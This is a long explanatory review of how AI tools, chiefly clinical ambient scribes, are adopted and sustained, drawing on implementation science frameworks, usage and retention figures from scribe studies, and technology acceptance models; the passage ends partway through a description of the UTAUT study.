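# Implementation science and AI tools: how users, organisations and context shape adoption and lasting use

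## Background: what implementation science studies and which AI tools are meant

Implementation science is the study of how practices and technologies enter routine use, and why they often fail to. It grew up in health care, where a treatment could succeed in trials yet rarely be used in ordinary clinics. *Making sense of implementation theories, models and frameworks* (Nilsen, 2015) distinguishes three ways a new practice spreads. Diffusion is passive, unplanned spread, dissemination is the active promotion of a practice to a chosen audience, and implementation is the work of fitting it into a particular setting. The field now has specialist journals and dozens of frameworks (organised sets of factors, stages or outcomes), most of them designed for clinical guidelines, treatments and prevention programmes.

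### Whether a tool works and whether people use it

*Implementation science in cancer prevention and control*, a review of ten years of grants from the US National Cancer Institute, describes the problem that gave rise to the field. The institute had funded many interventions that did well under highly controlled research conditions, but much of their value was lost because clinics and communities struggled to adopt them.

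Implementation studies examine whether people in ordinary settings use an intervention, in what form, and for how long. Trials, which test whether patients do better with an intervention than without it, provide little evidence on these questions. *Development of an implementation science informed “Test Evidence Transition” program*, a paper on cancer care in the UK, lists what efficacy trials usually leave out: what helps or hinders uptake, how the organisation alters the effect, how far a site can change the intervention before it stops working, and whether it will last.

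Good trial results do not predict whether a practice will be used, and wide use is not evidence that it works. A landmark trial of 1981 linked early treatment of diabetic eye disease to better outcomes, but only 38.4 per cent of patients with diabetes had the yearly eye examination in 1997 health-plan figures cited by Balas and Boren in *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (2000). Doctors gave lidocaine as a preventive drug after heart attacks for 25 years with no evidence that it worked, according to Morris, Wooding and Grant in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (2011). *Coproduction of Research Questions and Research Evidence in Public Health* cites a national US sample in which 82 per cent of middle schools had adopted some curriculum against substance abuse, but only 27 per cent were using one that earlier research had shown to be effective.

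### The 17-year figure

The best-known estimate in the field is that research takes 17 years to reach practice. It comes from Balas and Boren, who made two separate calculations. One reaches 17 years by adding up published estimates of how long each stage takes, from original research through publication and textbooks to clinical use.

The other starts from nine procedures, among them flu vaccination, mammography and the diabetic eye examination. For each, Balas and Boren divided the current rate of use by the number of years since the landmark trial. The average was 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure takes 50 ÷ 3.2 = 15.6 years to go from zero to 50 per cent use. They then subtracted 6.3 years, the minimum time for evidence to reach reviews, papers and textbooks, which leaves 9.3 years from then until the procedure reaches 50 per cent use.

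This estimate is rough because it assumes that nobody used the procedure when the trial came out and that use then grew in a straight line, and it counts use in half of eligible patients as success. Individual procedures also varied widely around the average. Clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks had reached 20 per cent use about 18 years after their trial, a pace at which 50 per cent would take about 45 years. Cholesterol screening had reached 65 per cent after about 11 years, and at the same pace would have passed 50 per cent in under nine.

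The stage-by-stage sum is no more reliable. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers on delays in medical research and found that hardly any two measured the same interval. Only one, Balas and Boren's, ended at implementation. One of the delays in its sum was estimated at 6 to 13 years, and including the full range gives a total of 17 to 23 years instead of 17. Two other studies also arrived at 17, but one had traced generations of citations in the care of newborns and the other gave an upper limit for the time from drug discovery to market. Morris and colleagues suspect that the estimates may agree because citation indexes and memories reach only so far back, which limits the length of delay a study can find.

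Writers kept repeating the 17-year figure despite this. A year after it appeared, *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (National Academies Press, 2001) restated it as "about 15 to 20 years". In *Does the “17-year gap” tell the right story about implementation science?*, Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025) looked at 135 articles from 2024 and early 2025 that cite Balas and Boren. Of these, 77 cited the paper for the 17-year gap and another 28 for the general point that implementation takes too long.

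Long delays do occur. *So what?*, a 2025 article on the field's impact, reports a newer study by Khan and colleagues of five cancer-control practices, in which lags ranged from 13 years (advice to quit smoking) to 21 years (mammography), with an average of 15. There is good evidence for a lag of more than a decade for practices like these, but not for a constant 17-year lag across medicine. Thomson and colleagues also object to the assumption that faster is better, and point to ivermectin, which doctors took up during the COVID-19 pandemic before there was mature evidence on it. This objection matters for AI tools because the 17-year account describes practices adopted after the evidence for them is complete, whereas people may well start using software that anyone can open in a browser before that evidence exists.

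### Diffusion of innovations

Implementation science grew mainly out of the work of Everett Rogers, an American scholar of communication who began by studying how farmers take up new methods. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, Rogers (1983) describes diffusion as a social process in which news of an innovation passes through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. An innovation is anything that seems new to the person considering it, however old it may be. Rogers argues that most people decide whether to adopt an innovation by relying on the opinion of someone like themselves who has already tried it, rather than by weighing up scientific studies.

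The S-curve follows from this. Suppose that each adopter tells two others, who each tell two more. New adoptions then multiply as cases do in an unchecked epidemic, until adopters start to run out of people who have not heard. Plotted as new adopters per year, the result is roughly a bell; plotted as a running total, it is an S, slow at first, then steep, then flat. Rogers puts the take-off somewhere between 10 and 25 per cent adoption and doubts that anyone could stop the spread after that. (The straight line in Balas and Boren's calculation has no such bend.)

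Rogers then divides the bell curve into adopter groups, using the average date of adoption and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the dates scatter around that average. The first 2.5 per cent of adopters are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent are early adopters, the next 34 per cent are the early majority, the next 34 per cent are the late majority, and the last 16 per cent are laggards. These percentages are not findings, because they follow from where Rogers placed the cuts and would be the same for any bell-shaped distribution. Rogers calls the groups ideal types and says that there are no sharp breaks between them. The scheme also fits poorly when some people never adopt an innovation, so saying that an AI tool has "reached the early majority" assumes that nearly everyone will eventually use it.

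More useful for later work were five attributes that affect the speed of adoption, all of them as the potential user perceives them:

- Relative advantage: whether the innovation seems better than what it replaces.
- Compatibility: whether it fits existing values, experience and needs.
- Complexity: how hard it is to understand and use. Villagers in Peru, whom a health worker urged to boil their drinking water, could make nothing of the germ theory behind the advice.
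- Trialability: whether people can test it on a small scale. Every farmer in a well-known Iowa study first tried hybrid seed corn on a partial basis.
- Observability: whether others can see the results, as they can see solar panels on a neighbour's roof.

A chatbot with a free account is about as trialable as an innovation can be.

Nilsen notes that scholars regard diffusion theory as the most influential theory in the wider study of how people put knowledge to use, and several determinant frameworks borrow the five attributes. But a large review of the diffusion literature, which *RAMESES publication standards* reprints as a model of reporting, found that the attributes predict adoption without guaranteeing it and that the "adopter traits" lack empirical support. It also found that hardly any studies had looked mainly at whether complex service innovations last.

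That last gap comes from how diffusion researchers worked. Rogers recalls interviewing an Iowa farmer in 1954 about a weed spray. The farmer described his own unusual ways of using it, but Rogers just ticked "adopter" on the questionnaire. Researchers didn't begin to study what Rogers calls re-invention, the changes users make to an innovation as they take it up, until the 1970s. Rogers also concedes that the tradition had paid more attention to the decision to adopt than to what people did afterwards.

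### Frameworks that describe and theories that explain

Early implementation research used little theory. Nilsen quotes a description of it as "an expensive version of trial-and-error" and cites a review in which only 10 per cent of studies of guideline implementation gave an explicit rationale for their methods. Researchers then produced so many models and frameworks that colleagues complained it was difficult to choose among them. Nilsen sorted them by three purposes: guiding the process, understanding what influences the outcome, and evaluating the result. The second purpose covers three kinds of approach, so there are five categories in all.

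| Category | What it provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Process models | Steps for moving research into practice | Knowledge-to-Action Model |
| Determinant frameworks | Lists of barriers and facilitators | CFIR |
| Classic theories | Explanations borrowed from psychology, sociology and organisation studies | Rogers's theory of diffusion |
| Implementation theories | Explanations that implementation researchers built or adapted | NPT |
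| Evaluation frameworks | Outcomes to measure | RE-AIM |

CFIR, the Consolidated Framework for Implementation Research, lists determinants in five domains. NPT, Normalization Process Theory, explains lasting use through four kinds of work that people do. NASSS rates the complexity of a technology project in seven domains. It is not on Nilsen's list but is closest to the determinant frameworks. RE-AIM, an evaluation framework, stands for reach, effectiveness, adoption, implementation and maintenance. Another evaluation framework, by Proctor and colleagues, names eight outcomes: acceptability, adoption, appropriateness, costs, feasibility, fidelity, penetration and sustainability. It leaves out patients' health because it is meant to evaluate the implementation, not the treatment, which is tested in trials.

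The important distinction in this table is between describing and explaining. A determinant framework can list leadership, training and cost as factors without explaining how they lead to use or disuse. Nilsen adds three practical concerns. Researchers tend to assess determinants one at a time, although two minor barriers may together block a project. Surveys cover barriers that the researcher chose in advance, and the barriers people believe are important may not be the ones that stop them.

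A theory is much easier to refute than a long list of factors. If a theory ties lasting use to a particular kind of work, a tool that lasts without that work is evidence against it. With a list, someone can nearly always explain a failure by finding an item that was missing. Lists can still stop a project team from forgetting something obvious, but evidence that a list is useful doesn't show that it predicts outcomes.

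In practice, the boundaries between these categories are unclear. Nilsen classifies the Theoretical Domains Framework, a sorted list of influences on behaviour, as a determinant framework because it leaves out the causal mechanisms of its source theories. *Using Theories, Models, and Frameworks to Inform Implementation Cycles*, a review about clinical decision support in hospitals, uses Nilsen's scheme but gives the same framework as its example of an implementation theory. Some critics doubt that theory is any better than common sense. Nilsen replies that a formal theory can at least be examined and corrected, but that whether it leads to better implementation is still a question for research.

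### The AI tools

Most clinical AI tools connect to the electronic health record, the software in which a hospital or practice keeps each patient's notes, test results and prescriptions.

Clinical decision support gives clinicians alerts, predictions or advice about a patient. Older systems follow written rules, such as a reminder that a flu vaccination is due. Newer ones use statistical models trained on past records to estimate a patient's risk. Balas and Boren recommended computer prompts as a way to speed up the slow uptake of research in practice. They cited a pooled analysis of 33 studies, with 1,547 clinicians, in which prompting raised the delivery of preventive care by 13.1 per cent. The effects ranged from 5.8 per cent for cervical smears to 18.3 per cent for flu vaccination. Decision support is now itself something that organisations have to implement.

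An AI scribe records a clinical visit and drafts the note for the clinician to check and sign. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes these products as turning speech directly into structured documents, such as notes and letters. They can save clinicians the time they would otherwise spend writing up the visit and entering it into the record.

General chatbots, such as ChatGPT, answer requests in ordinary language and can be used for many tasks, including drafting a letter to a patient, summarising a journal article or writing a student's essay. They matter most in research and university teaching, where no single system is as central as the health record is in health care. The most extensive evidence on lasting use concerns AI scribes. There is less evidence on academic work, and it comes mostly from surveys.

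Unlike a drug or a protocol, these tools can be changed by their supplier after launch. A licensed tablet contains the same molecule years after its trial, and a hospital protocol stays the same until a committee rewrites it. When software runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can replace the underlying model or add a function without users doing anything, so a trial result strictly applies only to the version tested. Rogers observed that hybrid corn left farmers little room for re-invention because its vigour was locked into the seed, whereas an AI supplier can alter a product already in use.

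The rules that apply to an AI tool can change when the product changes. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) tells organisations to monitor closely what their chosen product can do and make sure it has the right certification. Any scribe that generates summaries needs at least the lowest class of medical device status, according to a 2025 letter from Alec Price-Forbes, England's national chief clinical information officer, quoted in Mind the Product's *NHS clamps down on unregistered AI scribing tools*. An update that adds summaries to a plain transcription tool could therefore make it a regulated medical device after a hospital has already adopted it.

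Individuals can also start using these tools without their institution. The same letter said that products which did not meet NHS standards were "still being widely used in clinical practice", some as free trials. According to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt ‘safety risk’ AI projects*, it ordered NHS bodies to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with such suppliers and warned that individual clinicians could be liable. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* now tells staff to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it.

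Much of the literature is poorly suited to studying AI tools that people adopt on their own. The review reprinted in the RAMESES standards criticised diffusion research for concentrating on innovations that arise centrally and spread through official channels, and neglecting those that start at the edges and spread informally. A doctor on a free trial or a lecturer with a private chatbot account is more like Rogers's Iowa farmers, who decided for themselves what to plant.

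## Adoption, use and sustained use: what the numbers count

Rogers's questionnaire recorded whether a farmer had adopted a new method, but not how much he used it or for how long. Studies of AI scribes have much better data, because the software logs each recording. But "adoption" in these studies can mean anything from holding a licence to using the tool in a certain share of visits. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in a group of American emergency departments used a scribe for under 9 per cent of their notes, and that 91 per cent of users kept using it. Either figure alone would give a misleading idea of how the rollout went.

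### Proctor's outcomes and the RE-AIM measures

Proctor and colleagues published their eight implementation outcomes in 2011. *Ten years of implementation outcomes research*, a review of the work that followed, gives definitions that amount to this:

- Acceptability: whether the people involved find the practice agreeable or satisfactory.
- Adoption: the intention, the initial decision or the first action to use it.
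- Appropriateness: whether people think it suits the setting or the problem.
- Feasibility: whether staff can actually use it successfully in that setting.
- Fidelity: how closely they follow what its designers intended.
- Implementation cost: what it costs to put the practice in place.
- Penetration: the number of people who receive it, divided by the number who are eligible.
- Sustainability: how far the setting keeps it going as part of its normal work.

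Penetration is the only one of these terms defined by a formula, but the formula doesn't specify what to count. Moullin, Sklar and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the pragmatic measurement of sustainment*, note that researchers have counted both the people who receive a practice and the staff who deliver it. For a scribe, different counts can give very different results. In the emergency departments, 166 of 329 clinicians (50.5 per cent) used the tool at some point during the main study, but penetration measured by notes was less than a tenth.

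RE-AIM is about a decade older than Proctor's list and has five measures, some for individuals and some for organisations. *RE-AIM Planning and Evaluation Framework* (Glasgow, Harden and colleagues, 2019) reviews its first 20 years. The definitions below follow two studies that applied RE-AIM, *Evaluation of a workplace intervention to promote commuter cycling* and *Exploring the Integration of Consumer Activity Trackers*. The last column applies the definitions to a scribe.

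| Measure | Level | Definition | For an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Individuals | Number and share of people who take part, and how typical they are | Share of clinicians, or of visits, with the scribe |
| Effectiveness | Individuals | Effect on important outcomes, including harms | Time spent on notes, burnout, errors |
| Adoption | Organisations | Share of settings, or of staff in them, that take up the programme, and how typical they are | Share of clinics that offer the scribe |
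| Implementation | Organisations | How far staff deliver the programme as intended | Whether clinicians check each draft before signing |
| Maintenance | Both | Whether the programme becomes routine, and whether its effects on individuals last beyond six months | Whether clinicians still use it, and still benefit, after the launch |

"Adoption" can therefore mean one doctor's decision in Proctor's scheme, but in RE-AIM it is usually a percentage of settings. Under RE-AIM, a hospital that buys licences for all its staff has adopted the scribe even if half of them never open it. RE-AIM also requires researchers to report how typical the participants are, which matters for scribes because most of the studies below rely on volunteers.

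Terms for lasting use also vary. Proctor's list uses the term "sustainability" for the outcome, but Moullin and colleagues call it "sustainment" and keep "sustainability" for the features that make lasting use likely. They also quote a stricter definition, under which people must continue "at sufficient intensity" to keep achieving the programme's goals. A clinician who, a year after launch, records one visit a month would count as a user under a loose definition but probably not under this one.

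### From access to retention

Five quantities are easy to confuse. Access means a clinician has a licence and can open the scribe. First use is the first visit recorded with it. Active use is any use, or use above some threshold, within a stated period such as a month. The share of eligible visits is the number of visits in which clinicians used the scribe divided by the number in which they could have used it. Retention is the proportion of clinicians, among those who started by a certain date, who still use the scribe at a later date.

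Fewer clinicians used Cleveland Clinic's ambient AI scribe than had access to it. Merlino, Blue and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, count 6,130 eligible clinicians. Of these, 5,748 attended the training the clinic required before giving access, and 4,826 used the scribe at least once, which is 84 per cent of those trained and 79 per cent of those eligible. First use was lower in later groups, falling from 89 per cent of trained clinicians among those who had already tested other scribes to 73 per cent in the final wave of complex specialties. Staff from the scribe's supplier co-wrote the paper. The clinic's contract with the supplier set milestones for the number of clinicians brought on board, and a clinician could count towards such a target without using the tool much.

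The number of active users depends on the period counted. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) found that 7,147 clinicians in a Spanish hospital network had used the scribe at least once over 16 months, but that 4,397 used it in December 2025, the last month. Just over half of the 7,147 had used it 100 times or fewer. Some of the 2,750 who didn't use it in December had given it up, and others were probably on holiday, since activity dipped in August and December. A count for one month doesn't show how many were in each group.

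The share of eligible visits depends on which visits are counted as eligible. The Spanish team divided by all outpatient consultations, including those of clinicians who had never tried the scribe. Cleveland Clinic's figure of 70 per cent covers only "established users", clinicians who had used the tool at least 50 times. It therefore describes committed users and leaves out anyone who tried the tool for a fortnight and gave up. The numerator can be ambiguous too. In the emergency departments, clinicians started 17,780 recordings, but only 13,400, about three-quarters, led to a signed AI-drafted note.

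Retention is the hardest to measure because newcomers can hide departures. The number of active users in Spain fell only slightly between October and December 2025, from 4,633 to 4,397. At least 236 of October's users were not active in December, and the actual number is 236 plus however many of December's users had started since October. Only a study that follows the same people can determine that total.

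### What the AI scribe studies found

Two American randomised trials have compared scribes with ordinary note-writing, and their usage figures differ widely. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), which randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to a rival tool called Nabla, or to their usual methods. Over two months, physicians used DAX in 33.5 per cent of 24,696 visits and Nabla in 29.5 per cent of 23,653. Time spent in notes fell by 9.5 per cent with Nabla compared with the control group (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2). With DAX the difference was 1.7 per cent, too small to distinguish from no effect. Survey scores for burnout and workload suggested some improvement with both tools, but these were secondary outcomes, and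 the researchers said larger trials should confirm them.

The other trial took place at the University of Wisconsin's health system. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026), 66 clinicians started using a scribe in three waves, in random order, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Median use was 71 per cent of notes, more than double the UCLA figures. Part of the gap may come from the measure, since a median across clinicians, weighted by notes, is not the same as a share of all visits. Eligibility probably mattered too, because the trial accepted only clinicians who were willing to use the technology, completed the training and saw at least 20 patients a week.

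*Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, reports that burnout in the Wisconsin trial fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but this was not significant because the researchers had split the usual 0.05 threshold between two main outcomes. Time in notes fell by about 20 minutes a day. That result remained when the researchers removed extreme values, but an apparent fall in out-of-hours work became non-significant. The health system has since extended the scribe to 556 clinicians, who use it for 64.2 per cent of "applicable" notes. Use therefore stayed fairly high beyond the trial's volunteers, although the percentage again covers only some notes.

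In the largest controlled study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic medical centres. The study was not randomised, and at four of the centres clinicians had opted in. The researchers defined adoption as receiving access, whether or not the clinician used the tool. Using a method called difference-in-differences, they measured how each clinician's time changed after getting access and subtracted the change among colleagues without it over the same months.

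| Change per clinician | Everyone with access | Used in at least half of visits | Lower or unknown use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the health record, per 8 scheduled patient hours | −13.4 minutes | −21.3 minutes | −9.1 minutes |
| Time on documentation, per 8 scheduled patient hours | −16.0 minutes | −27.3 minutes | −9.8 minutes |
| Visits per week | +0.49 | +1.02 | +0.20 (not significant) |

Work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly, overall or among the heavy users. Across everyone with access, the savings were 3 per cent of time in the record and 10 per cent of documentation time.

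Counting access as adoption has an advantage because the estimate includes people who got a licence and barely used it, and a hospital that buys licences will have plenty of them. The estimate is therefore a fair guide to the effect of offering the tool, at least among clinicians who ask for it. But Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, a press release from one of the five centres, refers to the 1,809 as "clinicians using AI scribes", even though that number includes people who barely used them.

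The paper and the press release also say that only 32 per cent of clinicians (577 of 1,809) used the scribe in at least half of their visits. However, 452 of the 1,809 had no usage data, because some suppliers could not provide it, and the calculation counts them all as below that threshold. Among the 1,357 with data, the share is 43 per cent. The true figure could be anywhere from 32 to 57 per cent, depending on how often the clinicians without data used the scribe.

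The rollouts at Permanente and in Spain were bigger and had no randomised control group. According to Permanente's *AI scribes save physicians time, improve patient interactions and work satisfaction*, 7,260 physicians in Northern California used scribes in more than 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks. The top third of users accounted for 89 per cent of activations. If each activation was one visit, physicians in the top third averaged roughly 920 visits with a scribe, and the others averaged about 57, less than one a week. Permanente also puts the time saved at 1,794 working days in a year. Assuming an eight-hour day, that is about two hours for each of the 7,260 physicians.

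Other studies found similarly uneven use. *Ambient artificial intelligence scribes*, by Ma, Liang and colleagues, followed 45 physicians in a Stanford pilot for three months. Merlino and colleagues cite the pilot's median use as 52.5 per cent of visits, with the middle half of physicians between 17.9 and 81.0 per cent. Preiksaitis and colleagues found that the top 10 per cent of users in an academic emergency department accounted for 70.5 per cent of the visits recorded with a scribe. When use varies this much, the average share of visits is a poor guide to how often a typical clinician uses a scribe.

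The hospital network in Spain built its own scribe and left its use voluntary. The share of outpatient consultations with the tool rose from 2.7 per cent in September 2024 to 31.6 per cent in November 2025, then fell to 30.6 per cent in December. Over the whole period, clinicians used it in 2.34 million of 11.6 million consultations, or 20.2 per cent. The rise came both from more clinicians starting and from existing users recording more of their visits, but the overall percentage doesn't measure these separately. Consultations with the scribe lasted 15.0 minutes on average and those without it 14.7. These averages do not adjust for the type of patient or clinician, so they are weak evidence about whether the tool saves time.

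### How the denominator changes the conclusion

Kashiouris and colleagues studied 14 emergency departments of a health system in Virginia. In February and March 2026, about a year after the general launch, they classified 414 clinicians. They counted 202 as active users and 20 as dropouts. The remaining 192 were neither, and had presumably never taken up the scribe. From these few numbers one can produce very different summaries of the same rollout:

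| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many of all clinicians are active users? | 202 ÷ 414 | 49% |
| How many of those who took it up are still active? | 202 ÷ (202 + 20) | 91% |
| How many of all clinicians dropped out? | 20 ÷ 414 | 5% |
| How many active users have it draft over 40% of their notes? | 156 ÷ 202 | 77% |
| How many of all clinicians have it draft over 40% of their notes? | 156 ÷ 414 | 38% |

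All five figures are correct. The 91 per cent is good evidence that few people who took to this scribe later dropped it. It does not show what would happen if the hospital required the other 192 to use it, because the calculation excludes them. A finance director deciding whether to pay for 414 licences should look at the 49 per cent, and perhaps at the 38 per cent.

The paper describes the 77 per cent who use the scribe for more than 40 per cent of their notes as a share of "ED clinicians" in one passage and of active users in another. Only the second fits the numbers. High retention is what one would expect among clinicians who chose the tool, so Kashiouris and colleagues are wrong to argue that it answers the worry about self-selection.

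The earlier figures from the same departments also have problems. For the main study, from May 2024 to June 2025, the paper reports that 26,583 of 315,242 notes were drafted by AI, which is 8.4 per cent (the paper gives 8.6). It also reports 42,610 patient visits with at least one AI-drafted note. There cannot be more such visits than notes, so the two counts must use different data or definitions.

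It seems clear that users came to rely on the scribe for more of their notes. In the main study the median user relied on it for 16.2 per cent of notes, and a year later most active users were above 40 per cent. The share of clinicians who used it hardly changed, at 50.5 per cent in the main study and 49 per cent later, although the earlier figure counts anyone who ever used it and the later one only active users. Someone who looked only at the share of clinicians would conclude that the rollout had stalled and miss the rapid growth in the share of notes.

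### Does heavier use cause larger benefits?

Permanente's analysts found that high users saved two and a half times as much time per note as less frequent users. They called this a "dose response", a term from drug research for an effect that grows with the amount taken, and argued that it showed a need to encourage wider use. The five-centre study divided users into finer bands and found a similar pattern, with savings in documentation time rising from each band to the next. Lisa Rotenstein, who led that study, similarly said in the press release that clinicians need help getting comfortable with the tool so that they can use it often and get its full benefits.

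The most detailed estimate comes from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2026) studied 310 physicians there who had chosen to start using a scribe early, about 19 per cent of those eligible. In the 12 weeks after a four-week settling-in period, they used it in 58.7 per cent of visits on average. Each additional 10 per cent of visits with the scribe was associated with about half a minute less documentation per scheduled hour.

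Clinicians choose how much to use the tool, unlike in a drug trial, where researchers set the dose, so those who benefit may use it more. Suppose an AI scribe saves one doctor two minutes a visit but saves another nothing, because the second already has good templates. The first will probably use it in most visits and the second in few. Higher use would then be associated with more time saved, even though getting the second doctor to use the scribe more would save no time.

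Evidence suggests that heavy users differ from the start. In the five-centre study, heavy users had spent 7.9 hours in the record per 8 scheduled patient hours before they got the scribe, compared with 7.1 hours for the others with access, so they had more time to save. Permanente's likely adopters had also spent longer on notes, orders and chart review per appointment. At UCSF, most of the time saved went to physicians who had been slow at documentation beforehand.

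Rotenstein and colleagues compared each clinician with their own earlier record, so lasting differences in speed between clinicians cannot alone explain the result. Their method does not rule out that the tool works better for some clinicians than for others, as with the two doctors above.

Clinicians also choose which visits to record. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, a cohort study at Stanford by Preiksaitis and colleagues, describes a rollout in which physicians made that choice visit by visit, with no rules or prompts. Physicians used the scribe more often in less urgent visits and in visits without an interpreter. If clinicians start with the visits in which a scribe helps most, each further visit they add will bring less benefit.

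Comparing each clinician's AI-drafted notes with their ordinary ones controls for differences between clinicians, but not between visits. Kashiouris and colleagues made this comparison for 164 emergency clinicians and found no saving in editing time. The median difference was 0.17 minutes longer for AI-drafted notes, with a confidence interval from 1.00 minute shorter to 1.55 minutes longer. Clinicians also typed 722 fewer characters per AI-assisted note. But the study measured time only after the first draft existed, and a scribe saves time mainly by producing that draft, so the result does not show whether total writing time fell.

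The objection also has a weak point, because it assumes that clinicians can tell whether the scribe saves them time. The UCSF study suggests that they judge this poorly. In its survey, 86.5 per cent said that documentation took less time, but there was no significant link between how much time they thought they had saved and how much they had. Clinicians who can't tell how much time they save can hardly base their level of use on it, though they might base it on something related, such as how heavy their paperwork was to begin with. Heavy users also don't always report a better experience. In a Spanish survey, light, medium and heavy users gave similar ratings, although fewer than 8 per cent of those invited replied.

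None of the randomised trials establishes how the amount of use affects outcomes, because none assigned it. The UCLA trial assigned physicians a tool. They used DAX slightly more than Nabla, but only Nabla clearly saved time, which suggests that the product can matter as much as the amount of use. In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers tried two scribes in a random order, so this trial also varied the product.

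A better test would randomly choose some licence holders to receive extra encouragement, such as reminders. If encouragement raised use from 30 to 50 per cent of visits and cut documentation by two minutes a day, each extra percentage point of use would save a tenth of a minute a day. This calculation assumes that encouragement affects documentation time only by increasing use. A training course that also taught people to edit faster would violate that assumption.

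Some of the link is surely causal, since a scribe cannot draft a note for a visit that nobody recorded. But a light user whom a manager persuades to record more visits will probably save less than the 27 minutes that heavy users saved, and clinicians who already write notes quickly may save almost nothing.

### How long follow-up lasted

| Study | People | Measure of use | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
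| Lukac and colleagues | 238 physicians, about two thirds of them with a scribe | 33.5% and 29.5% of visits | 2 months |
| Ma and colleagues | 45 physicians | Median 52.5% of visits | 3 months |
| Adler-Milstein and colleagues | 310 physicians | 58.7% of visits | 16 weeks, including 4 to settle in |
| Afshar and Baumann | 66 clinicians | Median 71% of notes | 24 weeks, less for later waves |
| Rotenstein and colleagues | 1,809 with access | 43% of those with data used it in at least half of visits | At least 6 weeks each; firmest estimates up to 5 months |
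| Merlino and colleagues | 4,826 who used it at least once | 70% of visits, among those with 50 or more uses | 12 months |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | 414 clinicians | 49% active | 14 months for the main study; activity check about a year after general launch |
| Permanente | 7,260 physicians | Top third made 89% of activations | 63 weeks |
| Alcázar-Peral and colleagues | 7,147 who used it at least once | 2.7% rising to about 31% of consultations | 16 months |

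The randomised trials are all shorter than the six months that RE-AIM sets for maintenance in individuals. The longer studies are rollouts without random assignment, and their length is that of the programme, which may be much longer than any one person took part. For example, a Spanish doctor who began in November 2025 contributed at most two months to a 16-month study. The five-centre cohort has estimates up to 16 months after clinicians gained access, but the later ones are very imprecise because few clinicians had been followed for that long.

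Implementation studies often have short follow-up. Moullin and colleagues attribute this partly to grants that tend to end before anyone can see whether a practice lasts, and partly to the lack of an agreed point at which lasting use begins. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that the trial's researchers want longer studies at several institutions.

Sustained use means use that continues after special support has ended, so even a year may not be enough if the launch effort is still going on. None of these studies gives a date for the end of support. At Cleveland Clinic, the supplier provided a live chat line staffed day and night, and department heads had dashboards showing their staff's progress in training. Merlino and colleagues don't say when, or whether, the clinic withdrew any of this, so its 70 per cent after a year may still depend on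 help that most software eventually loses.

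## Acceptance: what individual users' beliefs explain

About a year after the general launch in Virginia, half of the emergency clinicians were using the AI scribe. Usage logs don't show why the other half weren't. One answer, from the 1980s, is that people use a system when they believe it will help them and won't be much trouble. Researchers have built a series of models on this idea, and many surveys of clinicians' attitudes to AI still draw on them.

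### The Technology Acceptance Model

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM) starts from two beliefs. Perceived usefulness is how far a person believes a system would improve their performance at work, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would take no effort. In TAM, both beliefs affect the intention to use the system, and intention leads to use. Ease of use also affects intention indirectly, because a tool that takes less effort seems more useful.

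In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) found that ease of use correlated with current use at 0.45 in one study and with future use at 0.59 in another. Usefulness correlated more strongly with use in both. Further analysis suggested that ease of use may affect use by making a tool seem more useful, rather than directly. On this account, a doctor who finds an AI scribe easy to use but spends as long correcting its notes as she used to spend writing them has little reason to keep using it.

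These early studies relied on what people said about their own use. ScienceGate's *Technology Acceptance Model* explains that researchers measured acceptance by self-reported current use and intention by self-predicted future use. *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model* reports a stricter test, in which people rated an email system and the researchers measured their actual use 15 weeks later. TAM predicted intentions well, but the results suggested that self-reported use may be a poor substitute for actual use.

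### UTAUT

By the early 2000s TAM had at least seven rivals. Venkatesh, Morris and colleagues (2003), in *User Acceptance of Information Technology*, compared eight models with 32 factors between them and merged them into one, the Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT). It has four main factors:

| Factor | What the person believes | What it affects | When it mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
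| Performance expectancy | The system will help them do their job | Intention | At every stage, especially for younger men |
| Effort expectancy | The system is easy to use | Intention | Soon after training, especially for older women |
| Social influence | People who matter to them think they should use it | Intention | Early on and where use was compulsory, especially for older women |
| Facilitating conditions | The organisation and its technology support use | Use itself | Later on, for older workers |

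Intention then leads to use, as in TAM. Facilitating conditions affect use directly because someone may intend to use a system but lack the help or equipment to do so.

Venkatesh and colleagues tested UTAUT on 215 employees of four organisations that were each introducing a new system. Two of the systems were voluntary and two compulsory. Employees filled in questionnaires straight after training, then one month and three months after the launch. System logs recorded how long they used the software over six months. The researchers used each round of answers to predict use in the period that followed. They then repeated the study with 133 employees of two other organisations.

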